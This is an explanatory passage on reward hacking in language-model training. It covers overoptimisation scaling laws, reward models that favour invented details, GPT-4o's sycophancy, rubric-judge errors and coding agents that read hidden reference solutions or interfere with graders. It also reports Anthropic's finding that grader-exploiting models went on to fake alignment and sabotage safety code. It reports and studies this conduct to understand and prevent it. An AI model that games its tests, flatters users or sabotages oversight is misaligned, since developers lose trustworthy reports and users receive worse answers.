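The same project also showed why learned rewards are attractive. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

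### Training past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains for too long on a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, which they called the *gold* reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

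They then optimised a language model against each small reward model in two ways. One was PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With both methods the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

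Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

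Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer and gain more. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. This differs from the abrupt failures Pan and colleagues found with larger networks in control tasks, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also found that a penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance.

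The design measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite the deceptive robot hand as an example of the second gap.

They could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that

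$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$ for simplicity, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also implies that developers should let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the data.

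Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and the plain logarithm 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The team selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and did not train one with reinforcement learning.

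Not every imperfect reward produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm. The damage depends on whether the reward's errors favour answers that optimisation can reach.

Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during training should delay the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while the tenth adds only $0.11\,\beta d$. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

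### What the unearned reward consists of

An overoptimised robot usually does something visibly odd, but a language model can gain extra reward through many small habits. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to list these habits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models built from the same two families. The reward models had learned from the same set of comparisons and were equally accurate, at about 80%.

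After 600 training steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Answers grew longer in training, from 218 to 847 tokens in one case, and length accounted for 14% to 30% of the unearned reward. To measure the effect of other habits, the team removed them from finished answers one at a time and rescored the answers. Formatting such as lists and headings accounted for 35% of the unearned reward when a Qwen model trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% under the Llama reward model. Length and formatting overlap, so their shares can't simply be added together.

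The most serious effects appeared when the team asked ordinary factual questions, and then asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

| Language model | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before this training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before this training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
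| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer. The two models had the same training data and the same accuracy but produced opposite faults, and neither fault could be predicted from the accuracy figure.

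Penalising length does not remove the underlying problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Some faults have nothing to do with length. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed.

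Wang and colleagues had more success with random audits. For a random share of answers, the software replaced the reward with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the original score had been far too high. When the average penalty was the same, auditing 20% of answers with small penalties worked better than auditing 2% with large ones. In practice, the auditor would have to be a person or an expensive model, and developers use a cheaper reward to avoid that expense.

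### An extra signal in the sum

The rewards for commercial chatbots resemble a roboticist's weighted sum more closely than a single reward model does. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

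On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

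Changing the weight on one of two signals can tip their sum in this way, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. At a weight of 0.5, it scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to favour it. GT Sophy's reward similarly balanced metres gained on a rival against points lost for a collision.

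OpenAI's account doesn't give the reward weights or isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's review before release is better documented. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. Sony AI faced a similar conflict a week before its first race, when test drivers objected to agents that scored highly on its reward, and it changed the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on the basis of testers' judgements like these, even when the metrics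 look good.

### A habit traced to one reward

A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial fault to a single reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

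Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests a loop in which some rewarded answers containing the habit became examples for later training, which strengthened it. The company removed the reward and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and developed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

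The goblins were harmless and easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, for example, could make such advice spread in the same way, and a word search would not find it.

### Scoring answers against a checklist

For tasks with no answer key, many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This weighted sum of readable terms has brought back some problems familiar from robotics.

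One problem is that the judge can wrongly mark criteria as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

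The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed things the answer had not said, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

The rubric can be flawed even when the judge applies it well. After training with the strong judge, checkers who used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same checkers preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.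 The team ran each set-up once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Adding up the criteria causes a further problem, because meeting easy ones can make up for missing a hard one. Suppose a rubric for answering a parent whose baby has a fever has six equal criteria. Four concern the emergency, including telling the parent to seek urgent care, and two concern general advice. An answer that meets everything except the urgent referral scores 5/6, while one that meets all four emergency criteria but omits the general advice scores 4/6. If the emergency criteria count only when the answer meets all four, the first score falls to 2/6 and the second stays at 4/6.

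*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this remedy. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the ordinary sum raised its rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening its answers by 42% didn't help.

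Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. This is clearly better than the sum but still well below the untrained model on the measure that matters more to a patient. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so the study doesn't show what doctors would think of the answers.

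Another repair keeps the rubric but varies which criteria count. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the software ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so no single trick earns a reward every time. When a model was trained on science questions with the ordinary reward, its score from a stronger judge peaked and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, the score still fell, but by 16.4 points. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues did not use it for training.

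### Coding agents and their graders

A coding agent may find ways to pass a test suite without doing the work, because it can read files, run commands and sometimes search the internet. This is a risk even though a test suite's pass-or-fail results make it seem safer than a judge.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) measured how often a coding agent exploited its evaluation during training. Without safeguards, the agent solved 40.2% of tasks honestly across three sets of software problems and passed another 28.6% through exploits. The team then filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions, and monitored the agent's actions as well as its test results. Passes through exploits fell to 0.6%, and honest solutions rose to 60.5%. If the two figures add up to the total, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone tracking only that rate would have concluded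 that the agent had got worse.

Some cheating was still associated with a higher pass rate after the tests were hardened. In the training data, the agent passed 60% of tasks overall, 41% when it interfered with the grading software, and 72% when it found an existing solution. Rewarding passes alone would therefore reinforce the habit of finding existing solutions.

The team's experiments support the claim that its graders needed repeated repair, but not its broader conclusion that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve. Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee for an imperfect reward, but it doesn't prove that every grader will fail.

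Other developers now try to exploit their graders before relying on them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, tested its grader with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work, and repaired it where they succeeded. The grader prevents the agent's code from changing the score or reading the expected answers, gives zero if tests fail to run, and uses public tests altered so that the agent cannot have memorised them.

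How often finished models cheat depends heavily on the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the reference solution and tests for 89 tasks in a folder the agent could open, and recorded whether it did. With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in 44.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

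These first figures may overstate dishonesty because the note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The rates after a general warning against unintended solutions are better evidence. They fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. With an order not to read that folder, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol but was still 16.3% for Gemini.

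Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two benchmarks from 2025. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the new benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a model's cheating rate or rank on one test doesn't measure its general honesty.

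### When cheating spreads

Anthropic reported a more troubling effect in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks with graders that it could exploit. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been rewarded for, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research.

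Anthropic tried several remedies. Preventing the cheating also prevented misbehaviour from spreading beyond it. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. The most surprising remedy, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing associates forbidden cheating with other bad conduct, and permission breaks the association.

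The researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary training. The remedies may also be less effective than they appear. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

### How the conditions differ from robotics

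An engineer can work out from a table of weights that a robot will earn more by standing still than by walking badly, but nobody can do this with the millions of parameters in a reward network. Wang and colleagues used eight kinds of rewriting and a statistical estimate for length, which together accounted for at most half of the unearned reward in their experiments. Rubrics are easier to inspect than a reward network but harder than a table of weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a rubric reward before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases and measuring the change in reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice took away only 0.9, less than the change caused by a harmless paraphrase. Training later produced the fault that these two results predicted.

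The backflipping robot began with random movements, like most of the robots in earlier sections, so it had to learn everything from its reward. Gao and colleagues started with pretrained language models that had also learned from human demonstrations. The usual penalty for drifting from its starting point keeps such a model near behaviour that is already reasonable, but it can also prevent learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, raising the penalty restored the quality of medical answers only once it was strong enough to stop the model learning. A pretrained model also starts with habits that a reward can strengthen. Both of Wang and colleagues' models invented details about nonexistent things in most cases before the reward model had any influence.

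Unlike a simulator measuring distance, a judge scoring text makes errors, and training reinforces outputs that benefit from them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria before training had begun to exploit it. Averaging several judges' scores reduces random errors but not shared ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias. The contrast with robotics is only partial, because robots also exploit errors in simulators, and a test suite measures the behaviour of real code.

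Revising a learned reward may take more work than revising a hand-written one. Jeon and colleagues could retrain their humanoid from scratch in half an hour, leaving no trace of the old reward. Changing a learned reward may require new labels, a new reward model and another training run of a much larger system. Old mistakes can also survive in the data, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. The first version may still take less work to specify with comparisons than with code, as it did for the backflip.

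A robot arm finds a loophole in its reward by chance. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. The agents in Roth and colleagues' study wrote out their reasoning about the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the reference solution counted as an exploit and decided it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2, which was forbidden to read the files, reasoned that running them might still be allowed. Agents that reason this way can find a flaw in a grader on the first attempt, without thousands of training episodes.

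The same ability lets developers influence an agent with written instructions, a tool that roboticists lack. A one-sentence instruction more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of opening the files. But the ability also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent may follow an instruction to satisfy the user or to score well with the grader. To separate these motives, OpenAI has described training a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then giving it tasks in which the grader rewards something different from what the user or developer wants.
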